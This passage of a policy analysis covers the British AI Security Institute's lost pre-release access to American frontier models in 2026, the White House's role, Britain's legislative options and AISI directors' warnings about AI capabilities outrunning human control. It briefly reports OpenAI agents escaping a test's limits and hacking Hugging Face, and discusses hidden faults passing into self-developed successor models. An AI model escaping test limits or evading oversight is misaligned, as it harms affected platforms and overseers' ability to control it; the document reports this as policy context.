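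The request was reportedly short-lived. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment.

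The next day Kanishka Narayan, by then the minister for AI, made the first official statement on the subject, confirming that AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Argon is a Google model, and the reported request was to OpenAI and Anthropic, so AISI could have been testing it whether or not the White House had reversed its position.

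Narayan said he was "very confident", because of conversations the government had had, that AISI would be able to test the latest models. This suggests that the minister had been given an assurance. He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", so he evidently did not think any such assurance would necessarily last.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November that access had returned after 17 days. That figure is the time between the reports in Politico and The Telegraph, and it probably understates the interruption. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, 41 days before Narayan spoke, and he did not say that AISI had since received it. If AISI was still waiting for that model in October, it had already missed any chance to influence the version Anthropic's partners were using.

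### The claim that Anthropic had never refused before

ITPro reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model for which AISI had been left out of pre-release testing. This is probably wrong, because Politico reported in 2024 that AISI had not tested Claude 3 before its launch.

| Anthropic model | Did AISI have it before release? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, March 2024 | Probably not | Politico's report, supported by a comment from an Anthropic co-founder |
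| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June and October 2024 | Yes, both versions | Anthropic's own disclosures, and a joint government report on the October version |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes, though it had no public release | AISI's published findings |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes | A minister's statement in the Lords |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | No | AISI's letter to Byrne |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Unclear | Press reports of the White House request |

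A more defensible claim is that Mythos 5.1 was the first refusal after regular cooperation began in 2024. Even this is hard to check, because AISI does not publish a list of the models it receives and Anthropic released several others over those two years. AISI's written admission that it had missed a named model was certainly new.

The two refusals also had different causes. In 2024 Anthropic said that testing before deployment was difficult to implement, apparently because there were no agreed procedures. By 2026 Anthropic and AISI had the procedures and had used them repeatedly. Better methods or faster tests, which the companies had asked for in 2024, would not have given AISI access to the newer model.

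### The argument over who should test first

The American official told Politico that the White House made the request because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared a new model with partners.

This argument is serious when applied to models that are good at hacking. If a new model can find a flaw in the software that runs a power station, so can anyone who gets hold of the model before the operator has fixed the flaw. Each additional group of users is another possible source of a leak. Trump's June executive order, with its voluntary review of up to 30 days, is based on the same reasoning.

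It is less convincing as a reason to exclude AISI, a government body that recruits from Britain's intelligence agencies and works with them on emerging threats. Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations on the day of its launch, and one more team of government testers would seem to add little to the risk of a leak. An American official might answer that those organisations needed the model to find their own weaknesses, whereas AISI only wanted to study it. But AISI's studies had helped developers strengthen their safeguards, which protects American users as much as British ones.

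The official's other reason was that the developers were American and that the White House had treated every new frontier model the same way, according to Stan. The test of GPT-6 Astra shows that such a policy need not exclude Britain. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra for American review, and the Cabinet Office said AISI had tested it before public release. Both could have happened if the Americans went first and OpenAI left enough time for the British to test it before launch.

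Time is therefore the main practical issue. If the American review takes the full 30 days and the developer launches on day 31, AISI gets no time with the model before release. If the developer waits another two weeks, AISI can run its automated tests and perhaps some manual ones, based on the test durations it gave in 2024. The White House could have had the American review come first without harming the British tests much if it had also asked companies to leave time for them, but none of the reports mentions such a request.

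Britain's case for early access starts from the fact that the harm can cross borders. The Cabinet Office said in September that the risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone". British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so a criminal who obtained Mythos 5.1 could attack the British ones even if Anthropic had never offered the model in Britain. When the UK government published AISI's first trends report in December 2025, Narayan said the institute was there to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact".

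Rapid progress makes delay more harmful. If hacking ability doubles every four months, as AISI estimated in April, it grows by about two-thirds in three months. A government that received each model three months late would be preparing its defences against attackers with considerably better tools.

There is also a case for more than one tester, because a second team with different methods may notice what the first missed. This is a reason for both governments to test models, but not for Britain to test them before the United States or at the same time.

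The 2023 Bletchley statement supports the American position more than the British one. It gave the home government the leading role, so the White House would be acting within the statement's terms if it reviewed American models first and brought in Britain when it chose to.

However, the statement did not give the home government an exclusive right to test. The White House could ask for a delay under the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI could refuse.

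Britain had even less to rely on in the case of Mythos 5.1. The statement's clauses on sharing results and protecting citizens covered countries where a model is deployed, and Anthropic had not offered Mythos 5.1 in Britain. The drafters apparently assumed that a model endangers the countries where people can buy it. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for a model that can help someone attack a computer on another continent.

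### Britain's plans for a law

AISI could not insist on seeing any of these models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that changing this would require legislation.

Before coming to power in 2024, Labour promised in its manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quoted this promise and criticised the government for not having introduced a bill more than a year after the election. It blamed the delay on competing priorities, and proposed making AISI the regulator and banning the development of AI that is smarter than humans. In January 2025 ministers had made a narrower promise to put AISI on a statutory footing.

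MPs returned to the subject after OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan dated 4 September, Chi Onwurah asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering "additional statutory requirements". She also asked how confident ministers were in the tests that developers ran before deployment. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which Onwurah chairs, had asked in 2024 which developers were refusing access.

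In the same letter, Onwurah complained about Matt Clifford, who had told MPs in 2023 that all the companies had signed up to give access. Anthropic had appointed him to a global lobbying role, and he intended to remain chair of ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. Her concern was ARIA's money and commercial secrets, but the appointment also meant that Anthropic now employed one of the few people who knew what the companies had promised in 2023.

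Byrne also wrote to the government about AI regulation on 16 September. In his reply a week later, Narayan (2026) said ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He neither promised a bill nor ruled one out. He also denied having sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before, and enclosed an article he had written for The Times.

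Politico reported the White House request the day after Narayan's reply. Two weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

The promised statute for AISI would not oblige companies to share anything, but a law that made early access a condition of selling a model in Britain would be much stronger. Such a law would probably have secured early access to a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI wanted to sell widely.

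Even the stronger law would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not selling it in Britain. If the American government used its export powers to forbid a company from sharing a model, the company could not obey both countries, and would presumably obey its home government and delay the British launch. British legislation would therefore be most useful when a company is reluctant to share its models, which was the problem in 2024, and much less useful when the American government is the one objecting.

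Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead concluded that AISI should depend less on early access. They suggested that AISI could help build a British industry of private AI testers by setting requirements for firms that check models used in critical infrastructure and letting the national accreditation service certify those firms. Several other national institutes and testers in the United States already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also wanted AISI to do more research on verification and on ways to identify and trace AI agents.

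These are sensible ways for AISI to stay useful if it loses access again, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledged that they would take it beyond its present remit. They would not replace the access it lost in September, because a certified British firm would have no more right to an unreleased American model than AISI has.

### The letters of November 2026

On 29 November, AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed Burnham on a further difficulty in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*: the risk that AI systems would soon develop their own successors with little human involvement. The government published the four-page letter the next day, when Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees.

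The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reported that signs of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement might appear only after the process had begun.

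They supported this with figures from the companies. In August, Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. The directors cautioned that much of the data came from the developers' own assessments and that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, according to Inc. Russia, a business magazine that summarised the letter.

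According to Inc. Russia, the directors warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Governments and independent researchers could therefore learn about a model's abilities very late.

Testing before release may come too late if a company uses a model to write code and run experiments for its successor. Mistakes or hidden faults could affect the successor long before an outside tester sees either model. Even if AISI received every model four weeks before launch, it could still miss the period that worried its directors most. Testing during training, which some Bletchley participants had suggested, would come closer to covering that period.

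AISI planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering risk management, the monitoring of frontier models and openness about automated research. The directors had observed that developers currently decide how much danger is acceptable and that outsiders often cannot check whether developers keep to their own limits. Voluntary standards could make companies' practices easier to compare, but a company would still have to agree to any check.

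Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the world was at a "tipping point". He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. That evening the government published his two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

Burnham wanted other countries to agree on four "guardrails". According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. The guardrail on independent experts is closest to what the Bletchley participants had accepted three years earlier, but Burnham did not say that the checks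 should come before release or that a government should carry them out.

The announcement included funding and a bill, but no legal right of access for AISI. The Budget had provided another £500 million for purposes including tests of frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools and hospitals. The bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, requires essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would help the country respond to attacks like the one on the Department for Work and Pensions that month, in which Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. It covers organisations that might be attacked, not the developers of the models.

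Burnham's warnings were far stronger than anything he had said in September. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quoted the Financial Times' view that the week marked a significant shift for a prime minister who had come to office in July with other priorities. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought it reflected poorly on Burnham that he had taken so long to change.

Burnham may find some of the developers easier to persuade than the White House. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In November, Dario Amodei published an essay on principles for AI legislation, including testing, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. On the day Burnham gave evidence, Amodei also said Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to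 make the model safer, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before the hearing, and planned to speak to Altman. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models, which they could decline.
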